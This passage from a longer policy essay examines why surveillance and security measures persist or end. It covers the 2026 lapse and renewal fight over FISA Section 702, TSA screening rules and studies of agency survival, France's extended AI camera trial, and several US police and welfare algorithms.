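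The searches have changed more than any other part of the programme. In a 2022 opinion, a court counted more than 278,000 improper ones, including searches for 19,000 donors to a single congressional campaign, according to Locke Step in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*. Official figures in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) show that FBI searches for Americans' data fell by 95%, from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose by about a third to 7,413 in 2025. Lawfare reports that FBI staff told the Justice Department's inspector general that the burden of approvals and written justifications was one possible reason for the fall.

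These counts may be too low. In March 2026 the surveillance court objected to filters that let analysts pick out Americans' messages without recording a search. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* contrasts this with the FBI director's claim that its searches were more than 99% compliant. Unlogged searches appear in neither the total nor the compliance rate. The ruling is still secret, although the government had to declassify it by 13 September. The fall in the counts is probably real, since the new rules made ordinary searches more difficult, but outsiders cannot tell how much of it came from analysts using the filters instead.

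### How much the agencies rely on it

McDaniel (2026) reports in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that, by the government's account, over 60% of the president's daily briefing draws on Section 702. The number of targets nearly quadrupled, from 89,138 in 2013 to 349,823 in 2025, under a law that Congress had to keep renewing. The increase may reflect new threats and the growth of online communication as much as any habit of the agencies.

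The 60% figure measures use, so it is weaker evidence of dependence than it sounds. A briefing item that draws on an intercepted email, a satellite photograph and an informant counts towards the 60% even if the photograph and the informant would have been enough. The oversight board had applied a stricter test to the phone records by asking what would have happened without them.

The board asked much the same question about Section 702 in 2014 and found much stronger evidence that the programme was useful. In about 30 cases, information from the programme had first alerted the government to previously unknown terrorists or plots, and in about 20 more it had helped an existing investigation. The board was therefore able to see the difference between the two programmes in a single year, using classified evidence. The cases concern only terrorism, and the agencies selected much of the evidence,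 but they had also selected the evidence for the phone records.

Operators of defensive AI will probably find numbers like the 60% figure easier to produce. An organisation can count the attacks in which its AI intrusion monitor raised an alarm. To learn how many of those attacks its staff would have missed without the monitor, it has to run a comparison, and few organisations will want to turn the monitor off to do so.

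### Why collection went on after 12 June 2026

Section 702 lapsed because of a dispute over an appointment, not because Congress had decided that the programme was a mistake. In spring 2026 legislators seemed to be moving towards a three-year extension with moderate reforms. Then Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing regulator known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence, and Democrats refused to renew the authority while he was the choice. On 11 June the House rejected a short extension by 198 votes to 218, with only seven Democrats in favour, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). Two years earlier, 147 House Democrats had voted to renew it, according to a fact sheet from the House Intelligence Committee Democrats.

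The statute expired at the end of the next day, but the collection continued. In *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the Congressional Research Service explains the five-step mechanism that allowed this.

1. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification, which sets out how the agencies will choose targets, handle Americans' information and search the data. They submit it to the surveillance court, which can approve it for up to one year.
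2. The court reportedly approved the latest certification in March 2026. The order is secret, but the Brennan Center calculates that it runs until 17 March 2027.
3. Under an approved certification, the government sends directives to communications companies, which oblige them to help.
4. When the authority lapsed in June, a transition clause took effect. Under this clause, any order, authorisation or directive already in force continues until its own expiry date.
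5. The companies therefore still have to hand over the data, and their legal protection against customers' lawsuits also continues. The court can enforce a directive and hold a company that disobeys it in contempt.

Once the statute expired, the government could no longer use it to get a new yearly approval, but the approval it already had stayed in force. The court had given that approval three months before the lapse, so about nine months of it remained. If the court had last approved the programme in July 2025, collection would have ended within weeks of the lapse.

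Some legislators doubted that this would work. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that no court had ever tested the theory. Rick Crawford, the committee's Republican chairman, feared that companies would lose their protection from lawsuits. The law's transition clause addresses Crawford's concern fairly directly by preserving that protection. Himes was right that this clause was untested, but there was a close precedent. After the temporary law of 2007 expired, a company argued that it no longer had to obey a directive issued under it. The surveillance court ruled in 2008 that similar wording preserved both the directive and the court's power to enforce it.

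Goitein told McDaniel that a company could be fined $250,000 a day for refusing, and that the court would have 30 days to resolve a challenge. Glenn Gerstell, the NSA's former chief lawyer, agreed that the lapse was not a "horrific risk", but thought it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could remove by passing an extension. Even a short refusal by one large provider could have left a gap in surveillance.

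By November there was some evidence of the lapse's effect. Jay Clayton, whom Trump had nominated as permanent director of national intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications the agencies collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, which cites The Intercept. Clayton still wanted a quick renewal, because internet companies might refuse to comply. His testimony on volume is credible, since someone asking for renewal has little reason to play down the damage. But we can learn almost nothing from it about how much the agencies depend on the programme, because they never had to work without it.

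Continued collection also made it easier for Congress to leave the authority expired, since doing so caused no immediate loss of intelligence. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported that the urgency had cooled by mid-July. The transition clause protects the agencies from a sudden stop, so a lapse gives opponents of the authority little change in practice.

### What would stop in March 2027

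Once the court's approval expires, the government will generally need an individual order for each target whose communications it wants to collect inside the United States. It will have to show probable cause that the person is a foreign power or an agent of one. If each application took a lawyer ten hours, a figure used only for illustration, applications for all 349,823 targets would take about 3.5 million hours, or a year's full-time work for some 1,900 lawyers. The government would not apply for everyone, and many current targets would fail the test because Section 702 covers foreigners who merely have useful information.

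Some of the collection could move to other legal authority. Before the lapse, the Republican chairmen of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked the administration to identify the targets it might lose and other ways of reaching them. If necessary, they wrote, it should draft an executive order to fill the gap. The NSA already collects communications outside the country under presidential authority. Removing Section 702 would therefore end that section's legal authority and the compulsory help of American companies, while part of the surveillance continued with weaker court oversight. People who want a rollback to protect privacy would have to consider that weaker oversight.

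### The renewal fight in late 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, but the old Congress stayed in office until January. Most of the fight is about which Congress will write the renewal. Clayton, the attorney general and the director of the CIA asked for action by 9 December and warned that delay would put lives at risk. Himes, who is expected to chair the House Intelligence Committee, also wanted the old Congress to act. He told The Hill that "it's going to be a very different 702" if the new Congress renews it (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*).

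Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, proposed adding the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. According to *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA* (Macon, 2026), he said the Senate did not have two weeks to spend on FISA alone. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, agreed that the renewal had to go into some larger bill. Congress had put a renewal in the defence bill before, in December 2023. If Congress does so again, members who want a warrant rule would have to vote against the whole defence bill to object.

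A coalition of 27 groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, asked congressional leaders on 12 November to keep the renewal out of that bill, according to Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026). The groups want agents to get a warrant or another court order before reading Americans' communications in the database. This requirement would not affect the collection of foreigners' messages.

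*Section 702*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the main legal argument against requiring a warrant. The government already holds the messages lawfully, much as it holds tax returns, so reading them is not a new search. The surveillance court has accepted this view four times, but a federal appeals court held in 2019 that searching the stored messages needs its own constitutional review, and a judge in Brooklyn later found that the FBI had violated one man's rights. The comparison with tax returns also seems weak to me as a matter of ordinary expectations, because people knowingly send the government their tax returns but not their emails.

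Congress had not settled the matter by early December. Negotiators were still working on the final text of the defence bill on 18 November, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, published on 4 December, reports no later decision. Congressional leaders were considering merging the defence bill with a government funding bill, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. The existing funding law runs out on 11 December, and both houses plan to leave Washington a week later. Dick Durbin, the senior Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, doubted that a renewal could pass before then.

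### Why one programme ended and the other did not

The programmes' measured value explains much of why one ended and the other continued. The phone records programme had almost no successes after years of use, and its successor cost about $50 million for each report that told the FBI something new. Section 702 had dozens of successes that an independent body had checked. The phone records case suggests that governments can end a surveillance programme that does not work, although ending bulk collection took 14 years from the first secret order, and it took a leak to start the public argument.

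Reliance also fits these outcomes, though it is hard to separate from effectiveness because agencies come to rely on programmes that work. Few people outside the NSA had adapted their work to the phone records, and the FBI could get most of what it needed with ordinary legal demands. Section 702 supplies intelligence for the president's briefing and supports investigations across several agencies. Baker (2026), who testified for renewal, told senators that the votes had become more precarious even though the programme was no less valuable. In 2024 an amendment that he thought would have crippled the programme failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie. One more vote would have passed this substantial change, but most of the reformers wanted to restrict the programme, and a much smaller group wanted to end it.

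The two cases also differ in who had to act. The NSA could shut down the successor to the phone records programme by itself, and it did so before the law expired. Once the law had expired, supporters needed a majority to restore a power that nobody was using, and they gave up after a few months. The agencies that run Section 702 want to keep it, so ending it depends on its opponents. The law lapsed in June, but the court's approval runs until 17 March 2027, so opponents would have to block every renewal until then, despite warnings that any attack in the meantime would be their fault.

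## Airport security and the survival of security agencies

Most people searched by the surveillance programmes of the 2000s never knew it, but everyone who flies from an American airport has stood in a security queue. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the federal agency that screens passengers and their bags, is therefore a good test of whether a measure is easier to remove when people can see the burden it places on them.

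### An agency that started large

Before September 2001, airlines paid private companies to run the checkpoints. Congress created the TSA that November, inside the Department of Transportation, and told it to replace the companies' staff with federal employees. Within about a year it had hired more than 50,000 screeners. In March 2003 it moved to the new Department of Homeland Security and continued to run the checkpoints as before.

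TSA has never shrunk much from that starting size, whereas government as a whole tends to lose part of what it gains in a crisis. TSA employs roughly 60,000 people today. Stewart and Mueller, an engineer and a political scientist who study the economics of security, put its cost at more than $6 billion a year by 2008. It now costs about $11 billion a year, perhaps a fifth more after inflation, and passenger numbers have grown too.

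Airports can return to private screeners, but few have. Since 2004, any airport has been able to apply to use contractors, who follow TSA's procedures under its supervision. According to TSA's *Screening Partnership Program*, a 2018 law directs the agency to approve an application unless the change would harm security, cost efficiency or the effectiveness of screening. In an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026), an official at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, said that 20 airports had private screeners and 440 had federal ones, and that the programme had plateaued years ago. One likely reason is that airports gain little by switching, because TSA pays for the screening either way.

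In 2026 airports had a much better reason to switch to private screeners. The Department of Homeland Security went without full funding from 14 February to 30 April, and so many unpaid screeners stayed away that some queues lasted hours, according to Aviation Week's *TSA Pushes Airports To Opt In To Privatized Security Screening*. Rose (2026) reported in March that waits at San Francisco, where contractors were still being paid, had averaged under ten minutes for a month. TSA then proposed Gold+, a scheme in which contractors would also buy and maintain the scanners.

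Only three airports agreed to explore Gold+, TSA's privatization scheme. Tampa, the largest, reviewed the terms for several months and kept its federal staff, according to Federal News Network's *TSA to replace ‘Gold+’ in privatization push* (2026). The screeners' union opposed the scheme and sued for records about it. TSA dropped Gold+ on 24 August and promised to develop the older programme instead. Even if every airport had joined, only the supplier of screening would have changed, and passengers would have gone through the same search under the same federal rules.

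### Nineteen years of taking off shoes

On 22 December 2001 Richard Reid tried to light explosives hidden in his shoe on a flight from Paris to Miami, and passengers and crew overpowered him. TSA did not generally require passengers to take off their shoes until 2006. It kept the rule until 8 July 2025, although from 2011 it let travellers who had passed a background check keep their shoes on in separate PreCheck lanes.

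Little prevented the government from ending the shoe-removal rule sooner. No agency had been built around it, no other system used its results, and the homeland security secretary could end it by announcement, without asking Congress. When Kristi Noem, then the secretary, ended it, she credited better scanners and the other layers of screening. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, reports that one of those layers was the stricter identity-card law that took effect in May 2025, though an identity check cannot find a bomb in a shoe. Noem also wanted faster queues before the United States hosted the World Cup and the Olympics, according to Due (2025), in *DHS*.

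The scanners may not have been ready. The department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, sent undercover testers through checkpoints with simulated weapons and explosives. The Daily Beast's *ICE Barbie Hid Report That Exposed Her Own Dangerous Blunder* relays a Wall Street Journal report that most of TSA's full-body scanners cannot scan shoes and that Noem's office had known of the problem since 26 August 2025. The department classified a key finding as top secret and limited access to 13 people. TSA's leaders were not among them, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, so they could not respond to the finding. In March 2026 the inspector general still had no evidence that anyone had carried out his recommendations. The department denied that Noem had ignored them.

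Ending the rule may still have been the right decision. Most European airports never made every passenger take off their shoes, and no shoe bomb has brought down an airliner leaving one of those airports. But Noem justified the decision by saying that the equipment could do the job, and her department's own testers found that it could not.

The limit on liquids has lasted longer. In August 2006 British police broke up a plot to destroy airliners with liquid explosives disguised as drinks, and TSA soon limited passengers to containers of 3.4 ounces (100 millilitres), a limit that still applies. Newer scanners use computed tomography to build a three-dimensional image of a bag, and at some checkpoints travellers can now leave their liquids packed. The Indian Express' *US Airport Security* reports that the administration is considering letting PreCheck members carry full water bottles, which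 TSA has not confirmed. Ending the rule safely means installing and trusting new machines at hundreds of airports, so it will probably happen in stages.

PreCheck members were also the first to regain the freedom, lost in 2001, to meet friends and family at the gate without a ticket. In September 2026, TSA began letting them apply to do so at 13 airports. Jeff Price, an aviation security professor quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *25 years after 9/11, the U.S. starts rolling back travel restrictions* (2026), points out that members give the government a lot more personal data in return. They skip some physical checks because they have accepted a background check.

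### What the cost-benefit studies assume

Stewart and Mueller have argued for nearly two decades that some aviation security costs far more than it is worth. Their method can be put in one line. A measure is worth having if

*C* < *p* × *L* × *r*

where *C* is its yearly cost, *p* is the yearly chance of a successful attack with no security at all, *L* is the loss from such an attack, and *r* is the share of the risk that the measure removes.

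Boing Boing's *Using cost-benefit to evaluate aviation security* (2008) gives the main figures from an early paper. Stronger cockpit doors removed 16.67% of the risk for $40 million a year, while air marshals, armed officers TSA puts on some flights, removed 1.67% for $900 million. If a successful attack would cost $100 billion, a round number chosen for illustration, the doors would be worth having if the chance of an attack were above about 0.24% a year, or one in 400 years, and the marshals if it were above about 54% a year. By these figures, the marshals cost about 225 times as much as the doors for each unit of risk removed, whatever the loss from an attack.

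The result depends on *r*, which nobody can measure directly. The figure for the doors is one-sixth and the figure for the marshals is a tenth of that, which suggests that both came from dividing up an assumed total. Stewart and Mueller's later *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security* (2013) assessed marshals, armed pilots and a second barrier at the cockpit door in the context of all the other layers of security, which matters because a marshal adds little if the door would have stopped the hijacker anyway. The Mershon Center's *Sky-high spending?* reports that Mueller proposed cutting the marshals by two-thirds and spending a small part of the savings on cheaper measures. It also gives his estimate that a passenger's chance of being killed by a terrorist is one in 80 million, but that estimate describes flying with the security already in place, so it can't be used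 to judge how much of the security we could do without.

The best argument for TSA is that it may deter terrorists from attacking airliners because they expect to be caught. If so, the small number of attempts is partly the agency's achievement. TSA (2026) made a broader claim when it announced its new strategy, describing a "zero-fail mission", and its administrator praised 25 years of "dedication and excellence". Taken literally, a zero-fail mission would justify any measure with some chance of stopping an attack, however expensive. Auditors and Congress have repeatedly urged the agency to weigh costs against benefits, and a review by the research organisation RAND found important deficiencies in the tool TSA used to assess risk, as Stewart and Mueller (2014) report.

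### Why a quiet record proves so little

Suppose a measure halves the yearly chance of an attack, from 2% to 1%. The chance of 20 years without an attack is then 82%, compared with 67% if the measure does nothing. Someone who initially thought the measure equally likely to work or do nothing should, after 20 years without an attack, put the chance that it works at only about 55%. For the same reason, a few years without an attack after the shoe rule ended will not show that ending it was safe.

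Undercover tests avoid part of this problem because testers can try to get past screeners far more often than terrorists do. The tests measure how often screeners miss a bomb, but not how often someone will try to bring one. Operators of defensive AI could use similar tests to learn whether a system still catches attacks, provided they receive the results.

With so little evidence either way, officials face the same uneven blame that helped prolong France's state of emergency. An official who ends a rule just before an attack is blamed even if the rule would not have stopped it, while nobody can prove that a rule still in force is useless. Officials can also be blamed when there has been no attack. In an April 2026 letter, Senator Tammy Duckworth demanded the return of the shoe rule, called ending it a "reckless act" and accused Noem, who had already left office, of gambling with Americans'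 security, according to WTOP News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its ‘shoes-on’ policy* (2026).

A rule can impose large losses on the public and still attract little attention. If taking off shoes took each of 900 million passengers a year 30 seconds, they lost 7.5 million hours in total, but no single passenger lost enough to campaign about it. The rule annoyed passengers enough that ending it was, according to the Journal, Noem's most popular decision. Officials can therefore gain by removing a measure that bothers nearly everyone, though they took 19 years to remove this one. Cutting the air marshals would not win them the same popularity, because most passengers never notice the marshals.

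### Do agencies ever die?

In his classic study *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman took the 175 organisations he could identify within the federal executive departments in 1923 and found that only 27 no longer existed in 1973. He counted an organisation as surviving as long as it kept a continuous boundary around its members, even if its name or work changed.

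A quarter-century later, Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) came close to the opposite conclusion. Lewis listed 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 had ended by the close of 1997. The article gives this as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. Because Lewis observed many of the agencies for only a few years, the percentages understate the gap between the two studies.

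| | Kaufman | Lewis |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies followed | 175 that existed in 1923 | 426 created from 1946 to 1997 |
| Ended | 27 (15%) in 50 years | 251 (59%) by the end of 1997 |
| Ended per 100 agencies per year | About 0.3 | About 3.8 |

The yearly rates are rough calculations from the published totals. Much of the difference comes from which agencies each study followed. Kaufman's count misses an agency founded in 1930 and closed in 1946, since it did not exist at either date. Kaufman also left out independent agencies, which may be less durable than those inside a department. Lewis followed each agency from its founding, whereas Kaufman's agencies had already survived to 1923.

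Their definitions also differ. Lewis does not count a change of name alone, or the transfer of a whole agency, as a termination, so TSA's move to Homeland Security would not qualify. But he does count an agency as terminated if its name, location and functions all changed, even when its staff and some of its work continued elsewhere. By that standard, Congress could end TSA by giving its checkpoints to a new office with a new name and somewhat different duties, and passengers might hardly notice. Lewis says that the functions of terminated agencies usually move to another agency. His finding is good evidence that governments can remove an organisation, but much weaker evidence that they stop doing its work.

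Just before his data begin, the same thing happened to the Office of Strategic Services, which ran American spies abroad during the Second World War. President Truman closed it soon after the war ended in 1945. Its spies went to the War Department and its analysts to the State Department, and in 1947 Congress created the Central Intelligence Agency.

Lewis found that agencies are most at risk when their opponents come to power. An agency's yearly risk of ending was about 67% higher when the president belonged to a different party than the president in office at its creation. The risk was 236% higher when one party had controlled both Congress and the presidency at the agency's creation and the other party later controlled both. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. TSA was created by a statute that the House passed by 410 votes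 to 9, so it had few opponents who might later try to end it. Many House Republicans had wanted to keep private screeners, and their party has since pressed for more of them without trying to end the screening.

Age also protects an agency from being closed. In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) model politicians as waiting for evidence of failure before closing an agency, because closure is costly and irreversible. The risk of closure peaks when an agency is about five years old. TSA reached that age in November 2006, three months after the discovery of the liquid bomb plot.

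## AI cameras, police algorithms and welfare algorithms: trials extended, tools withdrawn

Software that analyses street camera footage does not delay people as an airport queue does, and few of the people it watches know when it is running. France allowed it as a temporary trial for the 2024 Paris Olympics, and the trial may now run until the end of 2030. Several American cities, however, gave up police algorithms they had used for years.

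### A trial for the Olympics

A law of 19 May 2023 let French police and transport operators run AI software on footage from cameras and drones. According to Clubic's *Drones, vidéos, reconnaissance faciale* (2026), the software looks for situations defined in advance and alerts a human operator, who alone decides what to do. The law forbids facial recognition, any use of biometric data and automatic matching with police files. It limited the software to sporting, recreational and cultural events at risk of terrorism or serious violence, and to the transport serving them.

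A government decree then listed eight situations that the software could look for: abandoned objects, weapons, people or vehicles going the wrong way, people in closed areas, someone lying on the ground after a fall, crowd movements, overcrowding and fires. Officials interpreted "at risk" broadly. *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), a review by La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights group that campaigns against the technology, gives Taylor Swift concerts, a pop awards ceremony and football matches as examples.

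France's Constitutional Council (Conseil constitutionnel), which reviews whether laws comply with the constitution, upheld the scheme in its *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023*, with reservations about how officials could apply it. The trial was to end on 31 March 2025, after an independent committee had evaluated it.

The committee reported in January 2025 that performance varied a lot with the task, the operator and the position of the cameras. The software did fairly well at spotting people who entered closed areas or walked against the flow. It judged crowds less well, and some of its weakest results were for abandoned objects. At SNCF, the national railway, the software raised 270 alerts. Staff judged 62% of them false and 21 alerts useful.

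A security tool may still be worth using if only 8% of its alerts are useful, since an operator would gladly check 269 harmless bags to find one bomb. But as with intrusion monitors, a count of alerts doesn't show what staff would have missed without the software. The Games were a poor setting to test this because Paris was full of police that summer.

The Sénat, the upper house of parliament, reviewed the security of the Games and concluded that the results were too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it. It leaned towards an extension. A member of the law committee in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, similarly argued that the time allowed in 2024 had been too short to show what the technology could do, so the trial should continue, though not indefinitely.

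Extending a trial once is a reasonable response to weak evidence. But a tool used only at certain events, for a few situations, may keep producing weak evidence for a long time.

### Three extensions, one of them struck down

| Date | What happened | End date afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Olympic law created the trial | 31 March 2025 |
| April 2025 | The Constitutional Council struck an extension out of a transport security law | None: the trial had lapsed |
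| Winter 2025–26 | The law for the 2030 Winter Games revived it | 31 December 2027 |
| August 2026 | The RIPOST law extended it again and widened it | 31 December 2030 |

The first attempt to extend the trial, an amendment to a transport security bill, failed on procedure. The Council ruled that the amendment had no link, even an indirect one, with the original bill, as La Quadrature du Net (2025) recalled in a later submission to the court. By then the trial's end date had passed. Deputies were still debating a replacement in December 2025, so France had no legal basis for the software for more than eight months. Operators had to watch their screens unaided, as they had before 2023, and giving up the software at that point was probably easy.

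The second attempt succeeded, though its justification was odd. The Winter Games will take place in the French Alps in February 2030, but the extension in the Games law ran only to the end of 2027. Supporters could answer that Parliament had left too little time to prepare in 2023 and that starting early would avoid the same mistake. Allemand, Saulignac and colleagues (2025), for the Socialists, used *Amendement N° CL7* to try to delete the extension. Guitton, Bordes and colleagues, on the far right, proposed in *Amendement N° CL44* to limit the trial to the Games themselves, from 1 to 17 February 2030, and argued that such an important subject deserved its own bill. The law committee rejected both amendments.

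The third extension came in the RIPOST law, which targets illegal raves, dangerous driving, misuse of fireworks and other everyday disorder. During the Senate debate, the Socialist senator Marie-Pierre de la Gontrie listed what the software detected poorly, including crowd movements and weapons. Laurent Nuñez, the interior minister, called the software indispensable and said it merely helped operators facing a wall of screens, according to Public Sénat's *Loi « RIPOST »*. The Senate approved the extension.

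In June 2026 the Assembly's law committee deleted the article by adopting *Amendement N°CL318* (Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues, 2026). The government proposed an amendment to restore it. Amirshahi, Arrighi and colleagues, from the Green group, tried to keep the end date at 2027, arguing that no evaluation had convincingly shown that the software worked. The law Parliament adopted in July included the extension to 2030.

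It also widened the trial. Officials can now use the software in and around buildings open to the public that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence, either permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. The transport minister named the Gare du Nord in Paris, Marseille's main station and airports as candidates (Başhoruz, 2026, *France : le Conseil constitutionnel valide l’essentiel du projet de loi RIPOST*).

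The Constitutional Council upheld this part of the law on 14 August with one reservation. A three-month limit applies to each authorisation at a permanently exposed site, not to the whole extension of the trial, as La Gazette France's *Sécurité du quotidien* reported. Officials can renew each authorisation, so a station could run the software without a break from autumn 2026 to the end of 2030 on about 17 successive authorisations. La Quadrature du Net calls this quasi-permanent. However, an official must decide at each renewal that the threat persists, and opponents can challenge that decision in court.

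By the autumn of 2026 the wider trial had a legal basis, but Clubic reported in October that lawyers were still waiting for the interior minister's list of sites. The law doesn't cover street protests, and nobody reported any use of the software at the demonstrations of 17 October. Cities can't run their own versions. In January 2026 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, sided with the country's data-protection authority against Nice and ruled that no law allows systematic algorithmic analysis of camera footage.

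### What the word "trial" changed

Calling the scheme a trial made a difference. Its supporters had to win a new vote each time the end date approached, and they lost twice, once in the Constitutional Council and once in committee. The official evaluation made unflattering figures public. Officials have also kept to the eight situations and the ban on facial recognition. A permanent law passed in 2023 would not have guaranteed the repeated votes or the published figures.

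The label also made the scheme easier to accept from the start. La Quadrature du Net describes a strategy of small steps, in which each extension looks too minor to justify a full public debate and the technology becomes normal in the meantime. The group blames this gradual approach for making opposition harder, although gradual change is supposed to make correction easier. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST, quand Nuñez attaque* (2026) cites the precedent of police number-plate readers, which began as a two-year trial in 2007 and became permanent by ministerial order in 2009. The RIPOST law lets the state keep the data these readers collect for a year.

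Calling the scheme an experiment did not commit anyone to stop it. Parliament never decided in advance which result would count as failure, so inconclusive findings served as a reason to continue. In 2023 it could have required the trial to drop any use in which fewer than a third of alerts proved useful. That rule would have ended the detection of abandoned objects at SNCF, where the figure was 8%, but might well have kept the detection of people in closed areas. La Quadrature du Net also asks whether the evaluation committee will return for the new period. If it doesn't, the scheme will still be called an experiment but will lack the evaluation that made it one.

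A trial can also become a model for others. The Assemblée nationale approved a bill on shop theft that would allow a separate trial of AI cameras in shops, and its committee report drew on the Olympic safeguards. The bill has stalled, and an attempt to add its content to the RIPOST law failed. But La Quadrature du Net says that shops are still installing such software on a large scale, although the Conseil d'État and the data-protection authority consider it illegal.

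People who have used a tool may want it back even if it has never had a secure legal basis. Aulnay-sous-Bois, a suburb of Paris with 550 cameras, tested AI analysis between 2021 and 2023, partly to catch people dumping rubbish. The mayor had to stop when the Olympic law left the town out of the trial. He now wants to resume as soon as the law allows, according to Boursorama's *Vidéosurveillance et IA, sujet de discorde politique à Aulnay-Sous-Bois*. Twenty-three staff still watch the screens in shifts around the clock, but the head of the municipal police thinks that in ten years there may be no humans behind the cameras. If he is right, the town will by then no longer have the staffed control room it could fall back on in 2023.

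### Three American withdrawals

Los Angeles police began testing PredPol in 2011. The program used the type, place and time of recorded crimes to mark 500-foot squares where property crime seemed most likely on the next shift, and officers went there when they had time. Critics, led by the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, argued that recorded crime partly reflects where police already patrol, so the program would keep sending them back to the same poor neighbourhoods. In 2019 the department's inspector general could not tell from the available data whether PredPol had reduced crime.

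Michel Moore, the police chief, ended the programme in April 2020. He cited its cost, because the pandemic had cut the city's budget, and continued to defend using data to direct patrols. No strong group fought to keep the software. Its replacement, which the department called data-informed community-focused policing, still used crime data to choose areas for extra attention, and campaigners complained that little had changed. The software's maker closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which makes the ShotSpotter gunshot-detection system, hired its engineers and bought its patents.

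The best evidence in PredPol's favour is a field experiment that George Mohler and colleagues published in 2015. They estimated that patrols guided by the program cut crime by about 7%, but several of the researchers had a stake in the company. The effect of removing PredPol is hard to estimate because the pandemic changed both crime and policing in the month it was removed.

Chicago's withdrawal was much more contested. ShotSpotter uses microphones on poles and rooftops to locate gunfire. An analyst checks the recording and alerts the police, usually within a minute. Chicago installed it in 12 of its 22 police districts, mostly in Black and Latino neighbourhoods. In 2021 the city's inspector general examined about 50,000 alerts from 17 months and found that officers had recorded evidence of a gun crime in 9% of them. Officers responded to nearly 90 alerts a day without recording any such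 evidence, although some of those alerts were surely for real gunfire.

Mayor Brandon Johnson had promised in his 2023 campaign to end the contract, and cited its cost and weak results. He first extended it through the summer of 2024, when the city hosted the Democratic National Convention, and let it end that September. The police superintendent and most of the city council wanted to keep the system. A few days before the contract ended, the council voted 33 to 14 for an ordinance that would have kept the system, but Johnson refused to carry it out. Officers went back to relying on emergency calls, and the city asked companies to suggest alternatives.

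Supporters of ShotSpotter say it finds victims when nobody calls for help. The University of Chicago Crime Lab estimated that faster medical aid might save about 85 lives a year, but stressed that this estimate was very uncertain. Other research found that the alerts helped police recover more shell casings but did not reduce shootings, and that officers took longer to reach other emergencies while answering alerts. Chicago had fewer homicides in 2025, the first full year without the system, than in any year since the 1960s. This makes it hard to argue that removing ShotSpotter caused a disaster, but it doesn't show that the system was useless, because violence fell in many American cities at the same time. The drop in homicides also gave the mayor political protection he could not have counted on in advance.

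The New Orleans city council banned police facial recognition in December 2020, after the police acknowledged that they had used searches run by state and federal agencies. Homicides then rose sharply, the force lost officers, and the mayor and police chief asked for the tool back. In July 2022 the council voted 4 to 2 to allow searches in investigations of violent crime, despite objections from civil liberties groups. Officers had to send each request to a state centre and report the results to the council.

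Those reports showed few successes. Politico's analysis of roughly the first year counted 15 completed searches. Nine produced no match, and three of the other six pointed to the wrong person. In 2025 The Washington Post revealed that for about two years officers had also been receiving live alerts, which the city's rules did not permit, from a private network of face-recognition cameras run by a non-profit group. The police superintendent suspended the alerts. The council had limited what the police could request, but an outside supplier had continued to offer the function.

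In 2022 the council could not have judged from numbers this poor whether the ban was a mistake, because the police had hardly any results from before it. The murders were visible, but opponents of the technology could hardly point to a wrongful arrest that the ban had prevented.

A more recent wave of withdrawals involves cameras that read number plates. Flock Safety, founded in Atlanta in 2017, has a network of 120,000 of them across the United States, according to *Flock, l'entreprise de surveillance au cœur des controverses aux Etats-Unis* (Chatellier, 2026). Chatellier, who writes for the research laboratory of the French data-protection authority, attributes the company's success partly to price but mainly to the connections between its customers' cameras. Cases of misuse multiplied in 2026, and some customers ended their contracts, which he calls fairly new in the country. A town that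 leaves can take down its own cameras, but it loses access to other towns' sightings, and its residents still drive past cameras elsewhere.

### Welfare algorithms and who pays for errors

Besides police tools, governments use algorithms to look for fraud and risk among people who need help. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026), a study posted in July, followed six American systems to examine when they came to help people and when they came to police them.

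| System | Task | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|
| New York, unemployment benefit | Detects suspected fraud | Towards control: an emergency tool of 2020 became permanent |
| Michigan, unemployment benefit (MiDAS) | Detected fraud and declared it automatically | Towards control, then partly back under pressure from courts and new laws |
| Illinois, Medicaid (health insurance for people on low incomes) | Assigns patients to insurance plans | Towards control: extended to about 80% of recipients |
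| Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare | Scores reports of possible neglect or abuse | None, despite nine years of scrutiny |
| Washington state, foster care | Predicts which young people leaving care may become homeless | Stayed with support |
| Los Angeles County, homelessness | Finds people likely to lose their homes | Stayed with support |

Dedyaev graded each system at two or three dates on six features: whether it does what its sponsors declared, how well people can appeal, how firmly the law ties their rights to the system, where human judgement comes in, which results the agency advertises, and who bears the cost of a false alarm. The 84 grades are based on 52 documents. A system counts as moving towards control when, for example, appeals become harder or the law binds people more tightly to its output.

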